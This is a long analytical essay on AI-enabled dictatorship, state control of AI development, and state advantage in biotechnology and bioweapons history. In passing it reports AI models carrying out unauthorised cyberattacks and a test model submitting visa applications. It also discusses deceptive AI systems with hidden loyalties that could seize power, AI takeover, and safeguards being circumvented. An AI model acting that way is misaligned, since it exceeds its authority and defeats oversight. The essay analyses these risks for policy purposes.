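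Whichever side wins, a single company's refusal is a weak protection for citizens. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. A government can also use open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) points out that a government that holds a model's weights no longer depends on the vendor's policies. Refusal would work better if all the leading developers set the same limits and the freely available models were much worse than theirs.

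### Why such a regime might last

Dictators have more to fear from their own allies than from popular uprisings. Of the 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, coups removed 205, according to Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012). A ruler whose soldiers and police were AI systems would face far fewer people who could organise a coup. Forethought notes that after taking power, he could replace even the allies who had helped him.

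A ruler with advanced AI would need the population less, as Drexler warned in 1986. Governments that live on oil revenue often become less accountable because they don't need their citizens' taxes, and a government that could live on taxes from a few AI companies might become less accountable for the same reason.

The ruler would still die, and Caplan thought succession was the weak point of totalitarian states. The founder of an AI-run state could instruct its systems to keep enforcing his policies after his death. Copies of a model do not age, and a successor who wanted to relax the regime might be unable to if nobody had the authority to change the systems' instructions. But the founder could not foresee every situation, and whoever could repair or update the systems would have a chance to change the regime.

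A large enough lead in AI would also remove the threat from foreign rivals, and Forethought warns that a successful coup in the leading country could give the coup's leaders control over the rest of the world. But a tyranny can last without such a lead. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, through two successions and with a far richer South Korea next door. AI could make such lasting tyrannies more common even if no country dominated the others.

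### Reasons for doubt

A ruler who replaces his generals with AI systems has to trust those systems. He probably could not check them himself, and they might have a hidden loyalty to their developer, a flaw that foreign hackers could exploit, or goals nobody intended. Forethought accepts that deceptive AI systems might help someone carry out a coup and then take power themselves. A cautious ruler might keep several human forces to watch the AI systems and each other, as many dictators already do with their armies. But the risk would not deter a ruler who failed to see it, and his citizens would be no safer if the systems did turn on him.

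Institutions also have time to respond, because automating an army or a police force takes years of budgeting, contracting and testing, and legislators can attach conditions at each stage. Officials who expect to lose their jobs have reason to object. But a war or emergency could shorten the process considerably, because a government that thinks it is about to lose will accept systems it would otherwise have tested for longer.

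AI might also give a ruler a false picture of his country. Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI could worsen the poor information autocrats already get. People who know the state is watching hide their opinions, so a system trained on what they write will learn the opinions they pretend to hold. A revolt may then surprise the ruler. This is a good reason to doubt that he would govern well, but it is weaker evidence that he would fall. His systems could still track where people go and whom they meet, which is harder to fake, and he could more easily survive an unexpected revolt if his forces never refused to shoot.

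Citizens can use AI too. It can help journalists search public records, lawyers challenge thousands of prosecutions and organisers find allies. These uses are most valuable while courts and elections still function. But the state also has cameras, tax records, telephone data and the power to arrest people, which citizens would not gain from access to the same AI model.

### Safeguards

Forethought recommends that developers and governments agree on rules before AI can help with a coup, build the rules into the systems, and make sure several institutions can check whether they work. The table lists some of the main proposals and their likely weak points.

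| Safeguard | What it is meant to prevent | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Train AI systems to obey the law | Systems carrying out illegal orders | The law may be unclear or out of date, or the ruler's lawyers may claim that the order is legal |
| Divide control of military AI among several officials | One person ordering a coup | The head of state may obtain an exemption during a crisis |
| Buy military AI from several developers | One hidden loyalty or security flaw affecting the whole force | One developer may be so far ahead that everyone relies on its models |
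| Have outside experts audit models for hidden loyalties | A developer secretly controlling the army | Auditors may lack access to the training data or have weaker AI than the developer |
| Give legislators and oversight bodies access to advanced AI | The executive having far better advice than its critics | Developers may share the best systems late or not at all |

Training a model to refuse to help with a coup is also difficult because many of the steps are legal. Lobbying, searching for security flaws and auditing tax returns all have legitimate uses. Forethought therefore wants developers to keep logs and look for suspicious patterns over many sessions. But a developer cannot do this for a classified system whose logs it cannot see. Anthropic had no access to the Pentagon's prompts, so it could not have detected a breach of its terms this way.

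The dispute with the Pentagon also exposes a weakness in contracts. The report, written a year earlier, counted terms of service among the stronger safeguards because a government cannot change them on its own. The government could not change Anthropic's terms on its own, but it could still punish the company and turn to other suppliers. A law that set the same limits for every supplier would be harder to avoid, though in the United States the president might veto it.

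Forethought concedes that a determined leader could remove many of its proposed safeguards, but expects most people who might seize power to try only if it looked easy. It also argues that leaders have reason to agree to limits now, while none of them knows who will be able to seize power later. This argument is less persuasive to a president who already controls the security services and can guess that he will be the one.

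Legislators could at least require AI systems in the security services to obey a final court order even when the president tells them not to. That would settle the question that decided the imaginary president's case. The systems would only have to confirm that the order was genuine, not resolve difficult points of law. A president could still tell his engineers to remove the rule, but some of them might refuse.

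## Would one government-run AI project be safer than several developers?

If the government ran the country's only advanced AI project, an engineer who refused to remove such a rule would be defying the state, and would have no rival company to move to. But a single project might be safer than several private ones, because it would end the race between companies to build the most powerful systems first, and it might be easier to protect from foreign spies.

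### Routes to state control

A government can gain a good deal of control over AI developers without owning any of them. As a customer, it can use contracts to get early access to new models. It can also compel developers to supply it under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president make companies accept government contracts for goods he designates as critical. The Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, and Fortune magazine, quoted by SoylentNews, speculated that doing so would have been "a sort of soft nationalization" of the company's production. Export controls let officials decide which foreigners may use a model. Ownership goes further, and can range from a small shareholding to a merger of all the developers under the state.

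Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalisation usually begins with equity stakes, subsidies, security vetoes and companies' dependence on government contracts, rather than with a seizure. He thinks that by this definition it has already begun. The definition is very broad, and for the risk of misuse it matters more who can give the systems orders and who else has systems as good. A 5% non-voting stake would give a government income but no control over the systems. A contract for exclusive use of the best model could give it a monopoly even if it owned no shares.

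In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The commission wanted the executive branch to have authority to sign broad, multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Defense Department to give their supplies its highest priority rating, which moves an order ahead of other customers' orders. Despite the name, this was closer to a huge procurement programme than to a state laboratory. Critics pointed out that the commission offered little evidence that China was racing for AGI itself.

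Aschenbrenner had published a more detailed forecast five months earlier in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that some form of government AGI project would be under way by 2027 or 2028. He thought the government might employ the researchers directly, but that a looser arrangement, like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, was more likely. He expected the leading companies to merge more or less "voluntarily", Congress to spend trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He thought frightening events would bring this about, such as AI hacking critical systems on its own or the discovery of Chinese spies in the laboratories.

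### The United States by December 2026

Some of those warning signs have now appeared. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that models have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks and that industry leaders are urging Congress to act. But the government has not merged the companies or taken over any of their projects.

The US government came closest to taking control in June 2026. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to let the government vet their most advanced models for up to a month before release. Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreigner, including its own foreign staff, used its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, another company had warned officials that researchers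 could get round the safeguards and reach the models' full hacking abilities. Mondaq's *License To Model* reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it shut both models down for everyone.

Anthropic complained that the order did not specify the security concern. In a statement quoted in Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*, it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence for Mythos. The same day, at the government's request, another developer limited its new models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Government vetting was still voluntary, but any company considering declining it had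 just seen the order imposed on Anthropic.

The legal method was new. Hoefer (2026) explains in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that officials designed export rules for an identifiable item that passes from one party to another. If a foreigner asks an online model a question, it is unclear whether the export is the weights, the answer or the capability itself. Hoefer warns that a series of such orders could in effect become a rule without public debate.

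The measures that followed in the autumn were much milder. On 29 September Trump and executives of Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor what their models can do, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole process. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the government does not appoint the auditor and that the accord sets no common method of testing. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended the meeting but did not sign.

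On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", which is a committee of officials rather than a military branch or a laboratory. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, its charter requires it to review AI risks and recommend better responses under the government's existing legal powers. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that it adopted the charter on 15 October, which gives it until mid-February 2027, and that it discussed no new rules. But its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late incident reports, and the Pentagon's Emil Michael is building a system to collect the reports. The first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

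State ownership of AI companies has been discussed more than acted on. In June, Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders went much further, proposing a levy that would take 50% of certain companies in stock and place it in a public fund with voting rights and board seats, according to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026).

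In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a separate bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that developers of other advanced models would need authorisation from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, which could inspect the models and order companies to disconnect them. The bill did not get out of committee, but Sanders plans to revive it in January, when Democrats take control of Congress. It would give the government great power to stop private projects but would not create a government project.

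### China

China's government has more ways to control its AI developers than the American government does, but it has not announced a single national AGI project either. Several private companies compete to build the best models. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, Alibaba is an online retailer and cloud provider, and Zhipu is a start-up whose investors include city governments.

The Chinese state often controls companies through very small shareholdings. In 2021 a state-owned firm bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and appointed one of its three directors. Many companies have an internal Communist Party committee. A 2017 law requires organisations and citizens to assist the state's intelligence work. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the public have had to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The Wall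 Street Journal reported in 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States.

A Chinese company is also far less likely than Anthropic to beat its government in court. In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to start. Its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in a speech the previous month. If Chinese leaders wanted to merge the country's AI developers, the companies could do little to stop them.

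There is little sign yet that China's leaders want sole access to AGI. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for spreading AI through the economy, not for reaching AGI. Many Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, which would be odd for the government to allow if it wanted sole access. A secret military programme could exist alongside these companies, but it would compete with them for scarce chips. Beijing could also stop the publication of weights at any time, so its current policy is weak evidence of what it would do if it thought AGI was close.

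### Who should be in command?

Private ownership can also concentrate power. Aschenbrenner thinks the chief executive of a company with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the US government, because AI would have replaced most of the employees who could object. He would rather rely on the government's constitution, courts and elections, which have lasted for centuries. He argues that countries don't keep the state's nuclear weapons in check by giving nuclear weapons to private companies. But he also counts on generals to refuse illegal orders, and AI could remove that check by replacing the soldiers they command.

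People with quite different politics support public control of AI. The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, called AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. InternetUA's *Якщо “бульбашка” ШІ лусне* (2026) summarises a narrower proposal that the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders made in the Guardian. They want the United States to consider nationalising OpenAI and Anthropic if investors decide the companies cannot survive financially. That would save useful laboratories without giving the government a monopoly, since other developers would remain.

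Even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in March that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he did not think this likely on the current path, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. Adam Thierer disagrees in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), pointing out that every major technological revolution has produced calls for central control in the name of safety. His warning is fair, but AI differs from past technologies in that it could replace the army.

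Several competing companies can expose each other's abuses and sell the public similar systems. The public would lose this protection if one company used AI to speed up its research and got far ahead of the others. The choice would then be between a public monopoly and a private one, and voters can at least remove a government while elections still work.

### Forethought's comparison

The most systematic comparison is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note. It examines what would change if one project replaced all the competing Western ones.

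A single government-run project would probably reduce racing at home, because it would have no Western competitor. Companies that fear a competitor will build advanced AI first have reason to skimp on safety tests. The project's advantage may be smaller than it looks, because teams inside it could still race each other, and regulation could also slow down several companies. Competition can also improve safety, since companies look for faults in each other's systems, and some publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

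The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. A project that pooled all the West's chips might advance faster and widen the West's lead, which would give it time to pause when its systems become dangerous. But a central project might also be more bureaucratic and try fewer ideas. China could respond by merging its own developers, perhaps more efficiently than the United States, or by trying to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find it politically hard to pause.

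A single project could be more secure against theft, because there would be fewer systems to defend and the government would assign its best people to defend them. However, it would also be a more attractive target, and spies might attack it earlier. If it had more staff and buildings than the separate companies combined, spies would also have more ways in. Forethought concludes that centralising would protect model weights better against less capable thieves than against China, which has the skill to attack a hard target and would be more determined to do so.

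The authors are most confident that a single project would concentrate power. It would have more resources than any one company has now. It would have no competitors with the expertise to detect a hidden loyalty in its models, and less commercial reason to sell its best systems to the public. It would also work more closely with the government, so two centres of power that can now oppose each other would partly merge.

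The authors tentatively conclude that centralising would be a mistake, mainly because it increases the risk of a coup and a permanent dictatorship. They doubt that the benefits would make up for this, since China would probably speed up and the government could regulate and protect several projects. They hold more firmly that nobody should be very confident that centralising would be good. They also think that how well either arrangement is run matters more than the number of projects.

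### How much does AI takeover change the answer?

The risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans, could reverse this conclusion. Forethought considers this risk, but puts the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10% and admits that it has not modelled how that risk trades off against the risk of dictatorship.

The answer depends quite heavily on how likely an AI takeover is. Suppose the chance is 10% and a single project would cut it by a fifth, to 8%. If takeover and permanent dictatorship are equally bad, centralising is worthwhile only if it adds less than 2 percentage points to the chance of dictatorship. If the chance of a takeover is 50%, cutting it by a fifth raises that limit to 10 points. A takeover would also rule out a human dictatorship, so the more likely a takeover is, the less it matters which humans are in charge.

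More projects also mean more chances for one of them to make a fatal mistake. Suppose each has a 5% chance of building a system that escapes control and cannot be stopped. With five independent projects, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. This overstates the difference, because the projects would use similar methods and often share the same flaws. If they always failed together, five projects would be no more dangerous than one. But theft is also easier when several companies hold equally powerful models, because a spy needs to break into only the least secure company.

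It would also be fairer to compare how safe the two arrangements are when their systems reach the same level of capability, rather than on the same date, because one project might progress faster or slower than several developers. If it had all the chips, it might reach dangerous capabilities sooner, leaving less time to prepare. Bureaucracy might instead delay it, which people who fear a takeover would welcome.

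The best safety argument for one project is that it could slow down at the critical moment without losing to a domestic competitor, but its leaders would have to want to. Clayton explained the Super Intelligence Force by saying that "the risk of not being first is high", quoted in AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). A project founded for that reason would probably give up less of its lead for safety than its supporters hope. Separate companies might not do better, though, because the regulation meant to restrain them would come from the same administration.

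### How long could a monopoly last?

All this assumes that a government with a single project would stay ahead. So far, rivals have caught up with each new model in months. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models matched the best closed models after about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. The two estimates cover different models and periods, but neither shows a lead of several years.

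A seven-month lag could still matter. If the length of tasks that AI systems can complete doubles every 89 days, as METR measured, the leader's systems could complete tasks about five times as long as the laggard's. The measured lag may also understate the lead of a secret project, because it is counted from a model's release. That may be months after the company began using the model, and rivals learn a great deal from released models. In distillation, for example, a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A government that kept its best model to itself would cut off that source, but it would also give up the revenue from selling the model.

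Theft could end the lead much faster. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, concluded in 2024 that protecting a model's weights against the most capable states would require far more investment over several years. Aschenbrenner thinks private companies could never do this alone, and that this is almost enough to justify a government project. A thief gets only the model as it was when stolen, so the leader would pull ahead again if its research moved quickly. But if the stolen model can do AI research, the thief can use it to speed up too, and its main limit would then be its supply of chips.

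Chip controls could therefore prolong a lead even after the weights leak, because a country with a tenth as many suitable chips can run roughly a tenth as many copies of the same model. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the embargo was a bigger problem for him than money. But smugglers evade the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that they took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. In December 2025 Trump also loosened the controls by agreeing to let Nvidia sell one of its more powerful chips, the H200, to approved Chinese customers in return for the US government receiving a share of the revenue.

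Congress is now more worried about such leaks. In December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced two hearings, and AP reports that he did little to ease lawmakers' fears that more powerful chips could have reached Beijing. Even strict controls would not work forever, because they give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry. They might delay a rival by a few years, which would be decisive only if AI advanced very quickly in that time.

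Restricting foreign access to American models to preserve an American monopoly could also help foreign competitors find customers. A European bank that lost a model overnight, as Anthropic's customers did in June, might prefer a somewhat weaker Chinese model that it can download and keep.

These limits apply only to a monopoly over other states, and would do little to protect citizens from their own government.

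### Making a central project accountable

Some designs would keep the benefits of a single project while giving it less power. Forethought suggests limiting it to the first, most expensive stage of training and to safety tests. The project would then have to share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. It could also be banned from political lobbying, advertising and investing in media companies. The government would control the most dangerous step, but outsiders would have good enough systems to notice if something was wrong.

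Much the same could be done to the leading company in a private industry. One proposal would require it to sell its competitors the weights of any model trained with at most a tenth of the effective computation (computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms) used for its best model. If effective computation grows about tenfold a year, competitors would never be much more than a year behind. The rule would have to exclude buyers who could not protect the weights, or it would make theft easier.

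Aschenbrenner says less about checks, though he calls them one of the most important open questions. He notes that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and suggests the Senate confirm the new project's main officials. He also wants allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to take part, partly so they can restrain the United States. In 2023 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed a network of public laboratories in several democracies, which would avoid relying on any one government. Allies would have real influence if they supplied essential parts, as the Netherlands and Taiwan do for chips, but the United States would be reluctant to share command of a project it considered decisive.

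Public shareholding is a limited way to make a project accountable. Kalash favours small, non-voting stakes that pay into a public fund, which would share out the profits without giving officials control. Voting stakes would give officials control, but a government that owns part of a company also profits from regulating it lightly.

The weakness of all these designs is that the government could abandon them. A private company sells its best models because it would otherwise lose customers, whereas a state project would do so only because of a policy. Forethought has not seen a convincing answer to what would stop a central project from ignoring its checks once it had become very powerful. Sharing the models may be the most robust check, because once several companies are running their own copies, a president who wanted a monopoly would have to take them back. He could order the companies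 to hand them over, but they would know immediately and could challenge the order in court.

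## What could a government do with a lead in biotechnology?

A government that wanted a monopoly on biotechnology would have to seize far more than a few companies' copies of an AI model, because hospitals, universities, breweries and drug companies around the world already own much of the equipment and employ people who can use it. No state is likely to monopolize the whole field the way the United States monopolized the atomic bomb for four years. But a state could get well ahead in parts of it and use its lead to make weapons, bargain with other countries or control its own citizens.

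### What a few states could keep to themselves

Atomic bombs require plutonium or enriched uranium, which are made in enormous plants, but biology has no comparable bottleneck. Microbes reproduce, scientists publish most of what they learn, and the equipment keeps getting cheaper. Sequencing one human genome cost nearly $100 million in 2001 and several hundred dollars by 2022.

Peaceful and military research also overlap. *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* notes that work on an anthrax vaccine can lead to very similar work on an anthrax weapon. An inspector who found a laboratory doing this work would have to judge what its staff intended.

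The low cost of a biological weapon is easily exaggerated. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and several trained scientists, but it tried to make one in the early 1990s and failed. Much of the skill comes from practice, and states have more time and staff than a cult. Cheaper biotechnology will therefore probably help many governments before it helps many terrorists.

Large biological datasets are scarcer than equipment. Linking genomes to medical records takes years and the cooperation of hundreds of thousands of people. Britain lets approved foreign researchers use UK Biobank, which holds data on half a million volunteers. China restricts foreign access to its citizens' genetic data, and in April 2025 the United States began restricting bulk transfers of Americans' genetic data to China. A government could train AI models on data that nobody else has.

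A lead in AI models for biology may be short. In May 2024, Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and the molecules they bind to, but at first withheld the code. Other groups released comparable models within about six months.

Vaccines and the factories that make them may offer the most immediate power over other countries. In March 2021 India, a leading vaccine producer, held back exports during its own wave of Covid-19, and the international programme that supplied poorer countries fell far behind schedule. In a worse pandemic, a government with the only effective vaccine could choose which countries to supply first and what to ask in return, without having to threaten anyone.

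Countries without such factories also have some leverage because manufacturers need samples of new diseases. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing its bird flu samples, complaining that foreign companies would use them to make vaccines Indonesians could not afford. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but countries cannot ratify it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the resulting products. Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* reports that the negotiators then asked for up to another year. They still had no deal when their ninth meeting opened, according to UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou considered for WHO group co-chair post*. African countries proposed that states keep control of samples and data, and that manufacturers sign agreements to get access.

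### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union built the largest known biological weapons programme while it belonged to a treaty banning them. The United States had already given up its own offensive programme in November 1969, when President Richard Nixon limited American work to defence and ordered the destruction of the stockpile. He was under pressure over the use of tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*. There was also a strategic argument for giving up the weapons. The United States already had nuclear weapons, so it had little to gain from showing poorer countries that a cheaper weapon of mass destruction worked.

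The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. It bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but does not provide for routine inspections.

In April 1974, between those two dates, the Soviet government created Biopreparat, an agency that posed as a civilian organisation. It employed between 30,000 and 40,000 people in research institutes and factories, and their work included making diseases harder to treat. The agency was part of a wider programme that also included the army's laboratories. The offensive work continued until at least 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin ordered it to stop.

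Biopreparat's civilian cover helped keep it hidden because some of its factories did make ordinary products, though they could switch to weapons in a war. Many employees knew only about their own part of the work. Western governments suspected a weapons programme, but learned its size only when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described one ten times larger than they had thought. Kanatjan Alibekov, the programme's deputy scientific head, confirmed Pasechnik's account after moving to the United States in 1992.

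An accident had nearly exposed the weapons work a decade earlier. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk after workers removed a filter and did not replace it. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* gives the Soviet figures as 96 cases and 66 deaths. Witnesses put the deaths at about 105, and one article suggested as many as a thousand. The true number is unknown because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

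Soviet officials blamed the anthrax outbreak on contaminated meat, but the United States concluded that the anthrax came from a weapons facility. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented the meat story in the United States, where some scientists found it plausible. Moscow began to offer a few more details only around 1990, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*. Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992. Two years later the biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the facility.

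The Soviet case is strong evidence that a great power can cheat on a huge scale if nobody has the right to inspect. It also suggests that a state that keeps its promise may be unable to prove it. Alibekov, who took the name Ken Alibek, later wrote that he and his colleagues thought Nixon's announcement was a cover for continued American work, even though the American renunciation was sincere.

Inspections could have helped but would not have fully solved the problem. In the 1990s UN inspectors in Iraq collected enough evidence to force the government to admit that it had made biological weapons. But Iraq had just lost a war and had to accept searches that no great power would allow. The United States, Britain and Russia agreed in 1992 to visit each other's biological sites, but the visits stopped within a few years, and Western experts never got into Russia's main military laboratories. In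 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection agreement for the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that it would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats.

The Soviet programme was large but produced little usable power. Soviet leaders could not threaten anyone with the weapons without admitting that they had broken the treaty, and the weapons could not deter rivals who did not know about them.

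### Why states have rarely used these weapons

Japan is the main modern exception. Its army spread plague and other diseases in China during the Second World War and killed many civilians. In a 1942 campaign, thousands of Japanese soldiers reportedly also caught the diseases after moving into the area.

This kind of blowback is one reason for restraint. Another is delay, because infected soldiers can keep fighting for days before they fall ill. A biological attack would also be a poor way to disarm a nuclear power, since disease leaves missiles and submarines intact and the country's leaders would have time to retaliate. And commanders cannot predict an epidemic's effects, which depend on the weather, the victims' immunity and the response of their health services.

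Better design could make the effects of a contagious weapon somewhat more predictable, but a government could not fully test one without starting the epidemic it wanted to study, and a pathogen can change as it spreads. A weapon designed to target one ethnic group, which people also worry about, would probably miss many of its intended victims and harm many other people, because human populations overlap so much genetically. A government that relied on a computer prediction of a weapon's effects would endanger its own population if the prediction was wrong.

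A government could reduce the danger of blowback by immunising only its own side before an attack. Armies can vaccinate on a large scale. *The History of Anthrax Weaponization in the Soviet Union* reports that the Soviet Union gave an anthrax vaccine to more than 90,000 soldiers during the Second World War. Protecting hundreds of millions of civilians in secret would be far harder, because foreign intelligence services could notice the factories and clinics and obtain a dose. The attacker would also lose unvaccinated allies and trading partners. A large lead in vaccine production could weaken this restraint, because a government able to make and distribute a vaccine within weeks might wait until the outbreak had begun.

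A government may also worry less about a biological weapon infecting its own citizens if it no longer depends on their work. Most governments would still fear an epidemic that could reach their leaders, though a regime that expected to fall anyway might not.

The most important change is probably that a government could more easily deny an attack, because it could look like a natural outbreak. The Soviet cover story for the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax leak lasted thirteen years, even though anthrax rarely spreads between people and the victims all came from one area. But a government that denies an attack cannot use it to extract concessions. It could only hope to weaken its rival quietly, and it would risk nuclear retaliation if the rival discovered the attack.

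The same uncertainty could lead a government to blame a rival for a natural outbreak or an accident. In 2026 a worker at a plague research institute in the Siberian city of Irkutsk died of pneumonia. Russia told the WHO that the city had no plague cases, according to The Irish Times' *What do we know about death of anti-plague researcher in Siberia* (2026). Young (2026) reports in *Russia says lab worker didn’t die of plague* that the WHO wanted to know what had caused the pneumonia and why officials had initially monitored nearly 200 of the worker's contacts. Young adds that such institutes have helped prevent outbreaks but also once supported the Soviet weapons programme. Political Wire's *U.S. Escalates Pressure On Russia Over Siberia Lab Death* (2026) reports that the United States warned Russia that withholding details went against its international health obligations. None of this is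 evidence of weapons work, but secrecy gives other governments reason to suspect it.

### How much does AI help?

Most public research on AI and biological weapons is about whether AI could help a novice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far, in which 153 people with very little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks without human guidance. The tasks used a harmless virus to model the skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Half of the volunteers could use the internet but not AI, and the others could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters.

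The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. The table compares the results with what people expected beforehand.

| | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

AI did not noticeably help people complete the tasks, but so few succeeded that the trial could easily have missed an effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis pooling all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The volunteers with AI also got further through most of the intermediate steps. Together, these results make a modest benefit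 more likely than none.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone do it. The AI models also often gave wrong answers about genetic sequences, and a novice may not notice such mistakes. The researchers gave the volunteers a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker might lack. But developers have since replaced the models the volunteers used with more capable ones.

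AI developers' own findings are more worrying but less definite. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. In July OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT agent, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. These precautions are sensible when a mistake could be catastrophic, but they do not show how much the models help.

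Outside experts have begun to check these judgements. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section of a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, would-be attackers still face plenty of hurdles, but one expert quoted there thinks that a year later the situation is "likely to be, without intervention, a much more risky circumstance."

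Results for novices are little guide to what AI could do for a state laboratory. A state can hire experienced scientists, who already have the manual skills the volunteers lacked. They can also ask better questions and recognise wrong answers, as Hong and colleagues point out. Their problems are different too, such as choosing between designs or planning production. AI might help them much more than it helps novices, or hardly at all if they already know the information it provides. Anthropic has a separate, higher threshold for models that could substantially help a state programme with moderate resources and its own experts. It concluded that Claude Opus 4 did not reach this threshold, but that is little evidence about later models.

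AI could also make a secret programme easier to hide by reducing the number of people it needs. Western governments learned the size of Biopreparat from defectors. A programme that needed a few dozen scientists rather than tens of thousands of employees would have far fewer potential defectors, even if its weapons were no better than the Soviet ones.

### Genetics as a tool of domestic control

Genetic surveillance, in which officials use DNA to identify and track people, is already possible with widely available equipment. Human Rights Watch reported in 2017 that the authorities in Xinjiang, in western China, were collecting DNA from residents aged 12 to 65, partly through a free health-check programme.

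Police can identify people through their relatives' DNA, so they do not need a sample from everyone. The geneticist Yaniv Erlich and his colleagues estimated in 2018 that a database of about 1.3 million people would contain a third cousin or closer relative for roughly 60% of Americans of European descent. Investigators can then use family trees to narrow the search. This helps them solve murders, but it could also help a government identify who handled a banned leaflet, or find the family of a dissident who has fled abroad. DNA does not reveal what people think, so it would add to other kinds of surveillance rather than replace them. Courts can also stop governments from collecting everyone's DNA. Kuwait passed a law in 2015 to collect DNA from everyone in the country, but its Constitutional Court struck it down two years later.

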